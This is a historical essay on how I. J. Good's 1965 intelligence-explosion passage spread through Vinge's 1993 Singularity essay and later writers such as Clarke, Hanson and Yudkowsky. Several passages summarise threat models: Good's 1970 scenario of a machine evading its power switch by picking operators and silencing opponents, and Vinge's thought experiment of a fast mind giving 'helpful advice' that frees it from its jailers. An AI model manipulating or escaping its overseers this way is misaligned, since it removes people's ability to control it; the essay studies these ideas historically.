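# How Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay spread I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" passage

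## Good's passage and its readers before 1993

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that are better than people at designing machines build still better ones, which do the same, until human intelligence falls far behind. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), concluding that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Writers on artificial intelligence and its dangers still quote the passage. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was an early one, quoting it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge used the word "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict with present models. His essay was free to copy, and many people read it online.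 According to a common account, later writers learned of Good's argument mainly through Vinge's essay. That account is more plausible if few people quoted Good before 1993.

Good (1916–2009) broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. After the war they worked together at the University of Manchester on computers and on Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief. When the paper came out, Good was at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire. He later became a professor at Virginia Tech.

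Good's paper appeared on pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of Academic Press's series *Advances in Computers*. It grew out of talks at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in January 1963. Good finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, so he had probably settled the famous wording by then. Some catalogues date the volume 1966, perhaps because it reached libraries late, but the copyright date on Good's reprint is 1965.

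Very little of the paper concerns runaway machines. Good mainly develops a theory of memory and meaning, which modifies the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons firing together embody our concepts. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, which people would teach by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. The passage opens the second section, which discusses what such a machine would be worth.

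### The passage, step by step

Good starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine has to beat the best human at everything the mind does, and by a wide margin. A program that only played superhuman chess would not qualify, and neither would one that matched an average person at everything. Good does not claim at this point that anyone can build such a machine, but he does assume that intellectual performance can be ranked, so that "far surpass" has a meaning for writing a poem as well as for proving a theorem.

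Next he observes that the design of machines "is one of these intellectual activities", so by definition the machine is a far better designer than the people who built it. The deduction holds if design is a matter of intellect alone, but Good's introduction gives some reason to doubt that. He expects people to arrive at the first machine by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment", and experiments take time and equipment no matter who plans them.

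Good moves straight from better design to the explosion, which he says would "unquestionably" happen and would leave human intelligence far behind. This step assumes more than any other in the passage. A machine that outdoes its human designers can presumably do what they did, and so build its own equal. But it can build a better machine only if its extra design skill makes the product more intelligent, and a runaway also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. Suppose the second machine improves on the first by some amount, and each later improvement is half the one before. Every machine is better than its predecessor, yet the total improvement never reaches twice the first step. Good doesn't argue against this case in the passage or say how long a generation would take. People would end up far behind even without an explosion, since the first machine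 is by definition far ahead of them. For support, Good cites three of his own earlier works: a 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer D. R. Hartree, a 1959 IBM report and a 1962 essay.

Good then writes the line that people remember, "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". The word "need" allows for people to go on inventing for pleasure, though the machine could invent whatever they wanted better than they could. This assumes that the machine is willing to invent for them, so Good adds the proviso that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The order is odd, because the machine must already be cooperative before it explains how to keep it that way. Good does not say where this docility would come from.

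### The sentences around it

The paper opens with its boldest claim, two pages before the passage: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good never properly argues for it. He comes closest when he says the machine "will give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and hopes that machines might solve the social problems they cause, along with those that "microbes and men" have already created. He changed his mind about this late in life. James Barrat, who wrote a book on AI risk, points out in an extract on Gizmodo that people who quote the passage almost always leave out the opening sentence. Good's earliest readers quoted the opening sentence and left out the passage, which helps distinguish them from people who knew the passage from Vinge.

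Directly after the passage, Good says it is curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He discusses a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that this would be no great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He also answers B. V. Bowden, who argued on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good takes this as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He concedes that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thinks it "fairly probable" that one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.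 His reply depends heavily on that guess, which he does not support.

He then tries to estimate the machine's value. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, so Good proposed a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for the ultraintelligent machine, "although the sign is uncertain". He also writes that the human race might become redundant, and he raises the ethical questions of whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an obsolete one. Readers of the whole section therefore find much more worry than the word "docile" conveys.

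The forecast comes 45 pages later, in the conclusions, which Good labels as mainly his own opinions. He considers it "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century is out. He again calls it "the last invention that man need make", but this time immediately gives the reason, that an intelligence explosion will follow. He expects this to change society in a way nobody can imagine. This version omits the proviso and the word "ever". Vinge printed the forecast sentence below the passage, although it is a separate statement, and cut it off before the clause about the explosion.

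### Good's other versions of the argument

In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on the perceptron, an early kind of artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. IBM issued the text six months later as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), and its last page already contains the argument. Once somebody has designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", Good writes, and machines will take over every problem of science and technology, so that nobody will have to work. He says the outcome could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the matter, and that the important thing is to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

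In some ways this is the better statement. It requires only a machine that is good at designing machines, while the 1965 definition requires one that is far better than everybody at everything. It also states the worst case and makes safety depend on the aims people give the machine at the start, whereas the proviso relies on the machine to tell its makers how to control it. Someone who knew only the passage would have read a milder account of the danger than Good had given at IBM.

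In the lecture, Good also discussed how soon such machines might arrive and how fast the change would be, which the passage leaves out. He thought a really useful artificial brain would probably be built within the next century, and guessed that, if so, it would take roughly 13 to 30 years (20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half). He suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near a "critical size". In that case the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

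Others had come close to the idea before Good. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early thinking on AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes 1949 lectures in which the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size of complexity. Below that size, machines can only make simpler machines, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine making others more complex than itself. In 1951 Turing thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. However, von Neumann was talking about complexity, and Turing about machines that learn. Good's contribution was the idea that machine design drives the process, which begins once the first machine is better than people at that task. Von Neumann used the language of "critical size" and "explosion" nine years before Good did, but both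 men may have borrowed it from nuclear physics.

The 1962 essay, "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", takes up seven pages of *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection that Good edited with two colleagues. Good cites the essay and two other works in the passage, where he asserts the intelligence explosion.

Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), an article in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Most of it is a general forecast, in which he sorts computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. But he repeats that an ultraintelligent machine may be only a few decades away, and proposes starting an association to deal with the dangers. According to the extracts that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good hoped for a thorough discussion of "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980,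 and thought that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon justified starting at once.

The 1970 article also fills in much of what the 1965 proviso leaves out. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch, and Good replied by describing how a machine could get around this. The machine recommends its own operators, has them well paid, and picks older men who do not fear for their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It arranges for its opponents to be publicly ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. It needs no force of its own until it has already won, because people keep taking its advice. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians. This is hard to reconcile with the proviso, since a machine that advises people on how to control it is the kind of adviser Good was warning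 about.

Good also considered what would be lost if machines replaced people. If machines cannot be conscious, the result would be a "zombie world", busy and complicated but pointless. He gave such a world a value of zero, which he thought better than the negative value of a society in which most people live in misery. By 1982 he was suggesting that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and leave it to solve the ethical problems that philosophers had not solved in 2,500 years.

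### Arthur C. Clarke and other readers

Part of Good's passage first reached a large audience through *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), which the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published in the December issue of *Playboy*. Clarke first describes the intelligence explosion in his own words. He predicts "a kind of chain reaction" once machines reach the borders of intelligence, and says that within a few computer generations, each perhaps only months long, "the merely intelligent machine will swiftly give way to the ultraintelligent machine". He then introduces Good as a scientist "who has given much thought to this matter".

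Clarke quotes Good as having written that building an ultraintelligent machine would be "playing with fire", and that fire had once helped to "keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replies that this time we may be the other animals. He also paraphrases the opening sentence of the 1965 paper in a softer form, saying that the survival of civilization "may depend" on building such machines. He quotes the famous line as "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need make", which omits the definition, the step about machine design, the proviso and the word "ever". This sentence begins like the passage and ends like the forecast sentence, so Clarke may have combined the two. He may equally have used another text by Good, since the remark about fire appears in neither.

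Clarke comments on the line that "Need is the operative word here", and goes on to describe a future without work, in which people have to decide what their lives are for. He does not present the line as a warning. *Playboy* readers thus learned Good's name, his word for the machine and his best phrase, but not the title of the paper or the reasoning that connects the machine to the phrase.

Clarke reprinted the essay in *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*, a 1999 collection, and Jon Katz wrote about the book that September in *Can Androids Feel Pain?*, a column on the technology news site Slashdot. Katz took his title from another essay of Good's that Clarke mentions, which he dated to "a few years ago" (it is from 1962). He passed on the claim that human survival depends on building intelligent machines, but left out the "last invention". In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger posted *A Wicked Remark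 from Arthur C. Clarke* to the Extropians list, a mailing list where transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, discussed AI and the future. Fehlinger had read the article in his cousin's *Playboy* in 1968 or 1969 and had now found it again in the collection. The part he had remembered for three decades was Clarke's quip that the machines might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150. He does not mention Good. One man's memory proves little, but it illustrates how a reader could meet the argument in Clarke's essay and not remember Good.

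Julius Lukasiewicz's "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974) also draws on Good's 1965 paper. In the lines that Muehlhauser quotes, Lukasiewicz writes that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", or that the machine may take over and "render the human race redundant". Both ideas come from Good's paper, the first nearly word for word. Clarke's paraphrase lacks the phrase "early construction", so Lukasiewicz must have seen either the paper or a closer quotation from it. The quoted lines do not mention Good, the intelligence explosion or the last invention.

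Other authors resemble Good only in their ideas. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people have little choice but to keep developing intelligent machines, despite the danger, because a culture that does not grow will sooner or later succumb to a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster. This is a better case for Good's opening sentence than Good ever made, but the wording is Moravec's own. A writer named Cade predicted in 1966 that rival nations would feel compelled to build machines of superhuman intelligence and hand their governments over to them. Such ideas were common enough that an author could reach them without having read Good, so similarity alone is poor evidence of his influence.

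Few readers therefore seem to have drawn on Good's passage in print. On the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser refers readers to Good's own papers of 1962, 1965 and 1970, and then to nothing before Vinge in 1992. But he was collecting new ideas and calls his list incomplete, so he could easily have left out a book that merely repeated Good, and popular books on computers from the 1970s and 1980s may well contain more quotations. So far, Clarke and Lukasiewicz are the only two writers from those years whose sentences can be traced to Good's. Only Clarke credited Good, and neither is known to have printed the whole passage.

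## What Vinge quoted in 1993, and how his essay circulated

Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University, specialising in distributed computing and computer architecture. He also wrote novels, and *A Fire Upon the Deep* won the Hugo Award, science fiction's main prize, in 1993. According to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his university website, he first wrote about the Singularity in print in a 1983 column for *Omni* magazine. He made the case for it at length at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

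In *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady growth of computing power, and described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. In any of these cases, greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent beings, so each round would take less time than the one before.

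This is already close to Good's argument, though Vinge has not yet mentioned him. He does so when he discusses people who foresaw the Singularity, starting with John von Neumann. According to his friend Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann talked in the 1950s about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge objects that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He then quotes Good to show that people in the 1960s recognised some of what superhuman intelligence would imply. In Vinge's account, the word therefore comes from von Neumann and the mechanism from Good, though Good's mechanism covers only machines. Vinge again connected Good with machines in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he listed Good's paper under the success of AI research and cited other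 authors for networks, interfaces and biology.

### The quotation and the original

Vinge's quotation is much fuller than Arthur C. Clarke's. It contains the definition, the step about machine design, the explosion and the proviso, so a reader can follow the whole argument. Good's original paragraph, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, also has three reference numbers after "left far behind" and two sentences about science fiction after the proviso. Vinge left out the numbers, replaced the science-fiction sentences with an ellipsis, and jumped 45 pages in Good's paper to the forecast sentence.

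Vinge revised the essay for the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, where it ran as *Technological Singularity*. The quotation differs slightly between the two versions.

| Place in the quotation | Good, 1965 | Vinge, web text | Vinge, *Whole Earth Review* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "any man however clever" | "any any man however clever" | "any man however clever" |
| After "left far behind" | Three reference numbers | Nothing | Nothing |
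| After the proviso | Two sentences on science fiction | Ellipsis on its own line | Ellipsis within the paragraph |
| Forecast sentence | 45 pages later, with its reason | Straight after the ellipsis, no reason | Straight after the ellipsis, no reason |

The doubled "any" is obviously a typing error. Two online copies of the magazine text lack it, one on Hans Moravec's website and another with an introduction by Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. They count as only one piece of evidence, because both contain the same broken words ("predic ted", "nat ure", "mi ght") and so must come from one digital file. A book that reprinted the magazine's wording in 2013 also has a single "any", so the printed magazine probably did too.

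Vinge's cuts are harder to explain than the slip. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, left out Good's remark that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously, yet two paragraphs later he argued that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the Singularity's effects. He also ended the forecast sentence with a full stop after "need make", which cut Good's remark about unimaginable social change, the part of Good's paper closest to Vinge's own definition of the Singularity. The splice changes the tone too, because the proviso now leads straight into an unconditional forecast. Vinge does not comment on Good's date. Good had expected the machine before the end of the century, which was seven years away in 1993, while Vinge thought anything before 2005 would be a surprise.

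A later version of the essay partly restores the references. Vinge annotated the 1993 magazine text in 2003, and *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology edited by Max More and Natasha Vita-More, printed the result as *Technological Singularity* (2013). This version adds a note in square brackets after "left far behind", stating that Good "cites three of his earlier papers". Good did cite three of his own works, but they include a book review, so the note uses "papers" loosely.

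These details make it possible to trace some later quotations. Anyone who prints "any any man" has copied the web text. A writer who goes straight from the proviso to the forecast sentence and stops at "need make" almost certainly took the quotation from Vinge, because two people are unlikely to make the same 45-page jump and the same cut independently. If a quotation includes the reference numbers or the remark about science fiction, it probably comes from Good's paper or from somebody else's excerpt of it.

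If a writer quotes only the three sentences of the passage, correctly and without reference numbers, the wording doesn't show whether they came from Vinge or from Good. Vinge's version of those sentences differs from Good's only in the slip, which any careful writer would correct. The wording also can't identify a reader who discovered Good through Vinge and then quoted Good's paper directly. The comparison can therefore show that a particular writer used Vinge, but it can hardly ever show that a writer owed nothing to him.

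### Vinge's comments on Good

Directly after the quotation, Vinge writes that Good understood the essential point of the runaway but left "its most disturbing consequences" unexplored. One is that the machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is central to the proviso, since the "last invention" only relieves people of inventing if the machine works for them. The comparison has an obvious gap, because rabbits did not design people, whereas engineers would have some influence over the machine's goals. Vinge allows for this later, when he says that people are the "initiators" and can set the initial conditions, though he doubts that they will know which ones to choose.

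The verdict is fair to the lines Vinge quotes but unfair to Good. Good had warned of extermination in his 1959 lecture, human redundancy in the 1965 paper and a scheming machine in the 1970 article, and Vinge mentions none of these warnings. One of the three reference numbers he dropped was for the 1959 lecture, so his readers also lost the reference to the text that best answers his criticism. Anyone who knew Good only from Vinge's essay would have thought that he foresaw the intelligence explosion but largely overlooked its danger.

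Vinge probably did not know the rest of Good's paper well in 1993. He "took a close look" at it when he prepared the 2003 annotations, and he reports that it is "even more insightful" than his quotation. He was struck that Good had suggested human-machine symbiosis as a step towards the ultraintelligent machine, and had proposed chess teams of a human and a computer. Vinge's 1993 essay recommends letting such teams into chess tournaments but does not credit Good, which he would surely have done if he had remembered the proposal. However, the two extracts he quoted are far apart in the paper, so either he or someone who passed them on to him had looked at more than the famous paragraph.

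Vinge went further than Good in some respects. He thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, even if every government feared it, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first. He also thought some outcomes might be more frightening than extinction. In his view, a superhuman mind would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, and might build them into larger systems as components, some so single-mindedly devoted to their task that we would consider them mentally ill. Good's warnings of 1959 and 1970 concern what happens to people and do not cover this case.

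The two men also had different objections to controlling machines by built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Vinge believed that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines without such rules. Good (1986), in *Ethical machines*, treated the Three Laws as a useful start that could not settle questions of quantity, such as how to divide scarce resources. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might do better by maximising expected utility, but somebody would first have to decide how to compare different people's welfare and how much weight to give future generations.

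Vinge mentions Good again in the web text when he discusses K. Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology who wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler had proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge calls this "I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, with a dose of caution". The description is a little unfair to Good, who had included a condition about control. Drexler wanted people to impose the control from outside, while Good's proviso relies on the machine to explain how to control it.

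Vinge replies to Drexler with a thought experiment. Suppose you are locked in your house, and your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. You could do a decade of planning in a little over five minutes of their time, and eventually you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. The argument assumes that you want to get out and that your jailers act on what you tell them. Good's proviso satisfies the second assumption, because it has people asking the machine for advice on how to control it. This makes the thought experiment an even stronger objection to Good than to Drexler, though Vinge does not use it that way. In the magazine version, the prisoner just finds "a way to escape", which hides the connection to Good's proviso.

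Vinge also credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He brings it up after describing how a superhuman mind might use lesser ones. Equals often benefit from following the ordinary golden rule because they can return a kindness. Inferiors can do little in return, and treating them well gives a superior being no obvious reason to treat us well. Vinge admits that the benefit of following Good's rule is hard to state, and says that most of his friends do not believe in it. He suggests that people's ability to follow it might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is "in this universe". Near the end of the essay, he returns to the rule as a first glimpse of ethics after the Singularity.

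Vinge had no source for the Meta-Golden Rule, which he credited to Good. In his reference list he asks for help finding one, and says he clearly recalls hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s. People on the internet had pointed him only to related work by G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley on "metalaw", a body of principles for dealing with extraterrestrials. In the annotated version he still cannot find the reference. The rule would suit Good, who asked in 1965 whether machines could feel pain, but the attribution depends entirely on Vinge's memory. A later writer who credits Good with the rule and gives no source has therefore probably read Vinge.

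That writer is unlikely to have read Vinge's essay in *Whole Earth Review*. The magazine version leaves out both mentions of the rule and the comparison with Drexler, so Good appears there only in the quotation and Vinge's assessment of it.

### The copies

NASA printed the paper in the symposium's proceedings, *Vision-21: Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering in the Era of Cyberspace* (Conference Publication 10129), and also made it available through its technical reports server. The magazine version followed at the end of 1993, on pages 88 to 95 of issue 81. According to Brand's introduction, the idea of the Singularity had haunted him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), so he asked Vinge for a piece, and Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject.

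Vinge also put the essay on his university page. The page is undated, but its heading mentions the Winter 1993 magazine, so he wrote at least the heading around then or later. A private website carries a second web text as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. In this version he corrected a misquotation from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* but left "any any man" as it was. He also added a reference to Asimov, which moved Good from number 10 to number 11 in the reference list.

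The renumbering helps trace some other copies. In February 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net republished the essay as *What is the Singularity?*. The copy on Kurzweil's present website cites Good as number 11, so it descends from the second web text. Somebody corrected some of its spelling but missed the doubled "any". Moravec's undated page at Carnegie Mellon University has the magazine wording. *The Transhumanist Reader* also has that wording, with the annotations, although its copyright line directs readers to the different text on Vinge's own page.

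Many of these copies exist because Vinge allowed them in advance. The notice on his university page lets anyone copy, translate and distribute the entire article in any medium if they keep the notice. The magazine text and the second web text have a narrower notice, which allows only noncommercial copies of the complete article. A blogger reposted *The coming technological singularity* on 28 February 2009 with the notice intact. A computer engineering server at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok holds a copy, and The Decoder, a news site about AI, has also reposted the essay. Vinge mentions translations into Belorussian and Punjabi in his list of his nonfiction.

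Vinge required people to copy the whole article, so everybody who followed the notice also republished Good's passage, Vinge's verdict and a full reference to the 1965 paper, along with the mistakes. If Vinge had allowed extracts, people might have reposted the predictions and the discussion of the post-human world without the history.

Good's own paper was much harder to get. In 1993 a reader needed a library that took *Advances in Computers*, and copyright prevented people from freely reposting the paper as they could Vinge's essay. The earliest firm date for an online copy is September 2005, when Vinge thanked Robert Bradbury in the references to his talk and wrote that Good's essay "appears to be online", with a link to Bradbury's website. Virginia Tech's statistics department also has a technical report of the paper dated 5 March 2005, but the university's repository added it only in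 May 2019. The catalogue lists the file as three pages long, and the paper has 58, so the file may contain only the opening. Another copy was online by February 2011.

Vinge's thanks show only that Bradbury's copy was online by 2005. Bradbury could have posted it several years earlier, and a few readers may have found it before Vinge did. Unless he posted it very early, though, web users in the 1990s could read the passage for free in Vinge's essay but had to visit a library to read Good's surrounding text.

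## Singularitarians and Yudkowsky, 1993 to 2007

Members of the Extropians list, a transhumanist mailing list started in 1991, argued about Vinge's Singularity for years. Some became singularitarians, people who expect the Singularity and think everyone should work towards it. The list is the most likely place for Vinge's essay to have spread Good's passage. However, subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the posts now online go back only to 1996, three years after the essay appeared. Somebody may therefore have quoted Good on the list well before the earliest known example.

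Much of the argument in 1998 was about Vinge's claim that nobody can know what comes after the Singularity. Hal Finney, for instance, discussed the comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. He wrote that a butterfly understands nothing about humans but avoids them as it does other large animals. People might likewise predict a few things about superhuman minds without understanding them. This kind of dispute doesn't require Good's argument about machine design, which may partly explain why his name seldom comes up.

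### Yudkowsky and page 47

The most energetic singularitarian on the list was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At 17, he announced in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity". He said it would show "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", and it described the interim meaning of life as reaching the Singularity as fast as possible.

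Ten days later, Yudkowsky set out a short argument in a letter that he copied to the list (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). Computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, each doubling still takes eighteen months of their own time, but each generation thinks twice as fast as the last, so the doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on. These add up to three years, after which computing power is infinite. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and the three years of accelerating doublings bring the date to roughly 2025.

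This resembles Good's argument, because machines do the research that produces better machines. But Yudkowsky's argument was about speed, while Good's was about skill at design, and Yudkowsky named neither Good nor Vinge. His argument also assumes that research never waits for a factory or an experiment. Yudkowsky himself called it "totally implausible", partly because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days.

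Yudkowsky explained how he had come to the subject in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* on 7 September 1998. He had borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers*, a 1987 collection of Vinge's stories, from a library. When he read the second paragraph of page 47, his first thought was that Vinge was right. His next was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

On that page, Vinge describes extrapolating technology straightforwardly and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". He says the problem arises whenever people consider creating intelligences greater than their own. When people do create them, he says, history will reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The paragraph is about the limits of prediction, and Vinge says nothing in it about machines designing better machines. Yudkowsky does not mention Good anywhere in his account.

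So Vinge did make Yudkowsky a singularitarian, but with a book that came out six years before the essay. Yudkowsky does not say how he came across Good's words. He probably knew the 1993 essay by then, because elsewhere that year he gave Vinge's forecast as 2005 to 2030, the essay's dates, though he could have picked these up from other people on the list. If he read the essay, he would have seen Good's passage there.

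### Hanson's discussion of 1998

In 1998 Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea more critically. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were among the invitees who commented. Good, who was 81, was also invited but did not comment, so there is no record of what he thought of Vinge's use of his argument.

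Of the thirteen commentators, only Hanson himself and Max More mention Good. Hanson opened his comment with fragments of Good's paper, joined by ellipses. The quotation begins with the machine designing better machines and the explosion that would "unquestionably" follow, then skips to Good's prediction that such a machine would "more probable than not" be built in the twentieth century. The two passages are 45 pages apart in Good's paper but adjacent in Vinge's essay, so Hanson almost certainly took them from Vinge. In his next sentence, he calls Vinge's essay an "elaboration on I.J.Good's reasoning". He left out both the last invention and the proviso, reducing Good's argument to a forecast of an explosion.

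Hanson then attacked the step that Good had not supported, from better design to runaway improvement. If an engineer's task is to make itself 1% smarter, and the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves, each round takes about 1% less time than the one before. Any number of rounds together then takes at most 101 times as long as the first, so intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. Hanson thought the task would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice, and average IQ scores have risen steadily without accelerating.

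These comparisons are rather weak, since no student or factory worker redesigned their own brain. Chip design is a better one. Engineers had used better and better computers for decades, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up. Hanson attributed this to the engineers getting "smarter" while their design problems got harder. His example shows that a feedback loop can exist without causing runaway growth, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because people were still doing the designing.

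More wrote that Vinge, "like I.J. Good, expects an immediate intelligence explosion". He did not quote or cite Good's paper, so we can't identify his source from the wording, though he was writing about Vinge at the time. The word "immediate" fits Vinge better, as Good's passage contains no timescale. More was confident that people would build human-level AI but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He argued that people already have human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. Good's definition avoids this objection by starting with a machine that is already far more intelligent than anyone, but More's doubt then applies to the earlier stage, when people are still trying to build that machine.

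Yudkowsky considered this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), describing an AI's progress in terms of its computing power, its intelligence, and the efficiency with which it turns one into the other. A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code better, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again. The process takes off if each gain produces another at least as large, but the AI gets stuck if the gains become too small.

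Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to get stuck, if at all, before it reached human level, while it could tune its code but did not yet understand its own architecture. He admitted that Max More might be right, because all humans have roughly the same intelligence and this could be the level where every mind stalls. But he replied that human intelligence does not wire the human brain, so the human case is weak evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself. He thought an AI would spend at most ten years at human level before surpassing it. This argument is much more careful than the one about doubling speeds, and it supplies a condition for a runaway that is missing from Good's passage.

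Yudkowsky quotes a paragraph from More that begins one sentence after More's remark about Good, and he lists Hanson among the people he is answering. He must therefore have seen Good's name, and very probably the term "intelligence explosion", by the time he wrote the reply, but he answered More without mentioning Good.

In his own comment for Hanson, Yudkowsky said his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He thought a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is good, so he opposed giving it fixed goals. He argued that an instruction to "serve humans" would fail if the machine could redefine "serve" or "humans". Good had recommended almost exactly that aim in his 1959 lecture, though nothing suggests Yudkowsky knew of it. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He could conceive of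 one whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would build it.

Towards the end of the open debate, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past advances. He still thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but his basic position did not include that or machines that design machines. Hanson gave up in frustration, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

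### First mentions of Good

Yudkowsky's earliest known mention of Good is in *Whose fault are the infinities?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a post of 21 December 1999. He asked the list whether he had been the first to suggest that the feedback between intelligence and its own enhancement might go to infinity. He dated the first version of "Staring Into The Singularity" to early 1996, some months before he announced it. He credited the feedback itself to Vinge, "as far back as" the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and to "I.J. Good before that".

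Yudkowsky does not quote Good or cite a paper, so his source cannot be identified from the wording. It is a little surprising that he credits Vinge's novel rather than the essay, which explains the feedback at greater length and quotes Good on it. Hanson's and More's comments are at least as likely to have been his source for Good. But Hanson had taken his quotation from Vinge, so in that case Yudkowsky would still have got Good's name indirectly from the essay.

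A letter from Yudkowsky in the March 2000 issue of *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, also suggests that the essay was not his main reference. The letter, which Yudkowsky (2001) reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?*, gives a short history of the word "Singularity" and quotes page 47 at length. Yudkowsky writes that Vinge was the first person to apply the word to the future. The 1993 essay reports an earlier use by von Neumann, which Yudkowsky would have seen if he had the essay at hand, although he may have agreed with Vinge that von Neumann meant something else. The letter does not mention Good either, but this is weaker evidence because Yudkowsky was explaining the word "Singularity" and Good's term was "explosion".

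Bostrom was slower to name Good. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, though Bostrom also counts computer networks and living brain tissue. He then describes AIs helping to build better AIs, "and so forth", without crediting anyone. He adds two points that are not in Good's passage, that faster processors would speed up an AI even if it learned nothing new, and that one AI might be able to copy another's skills without repeating the training.

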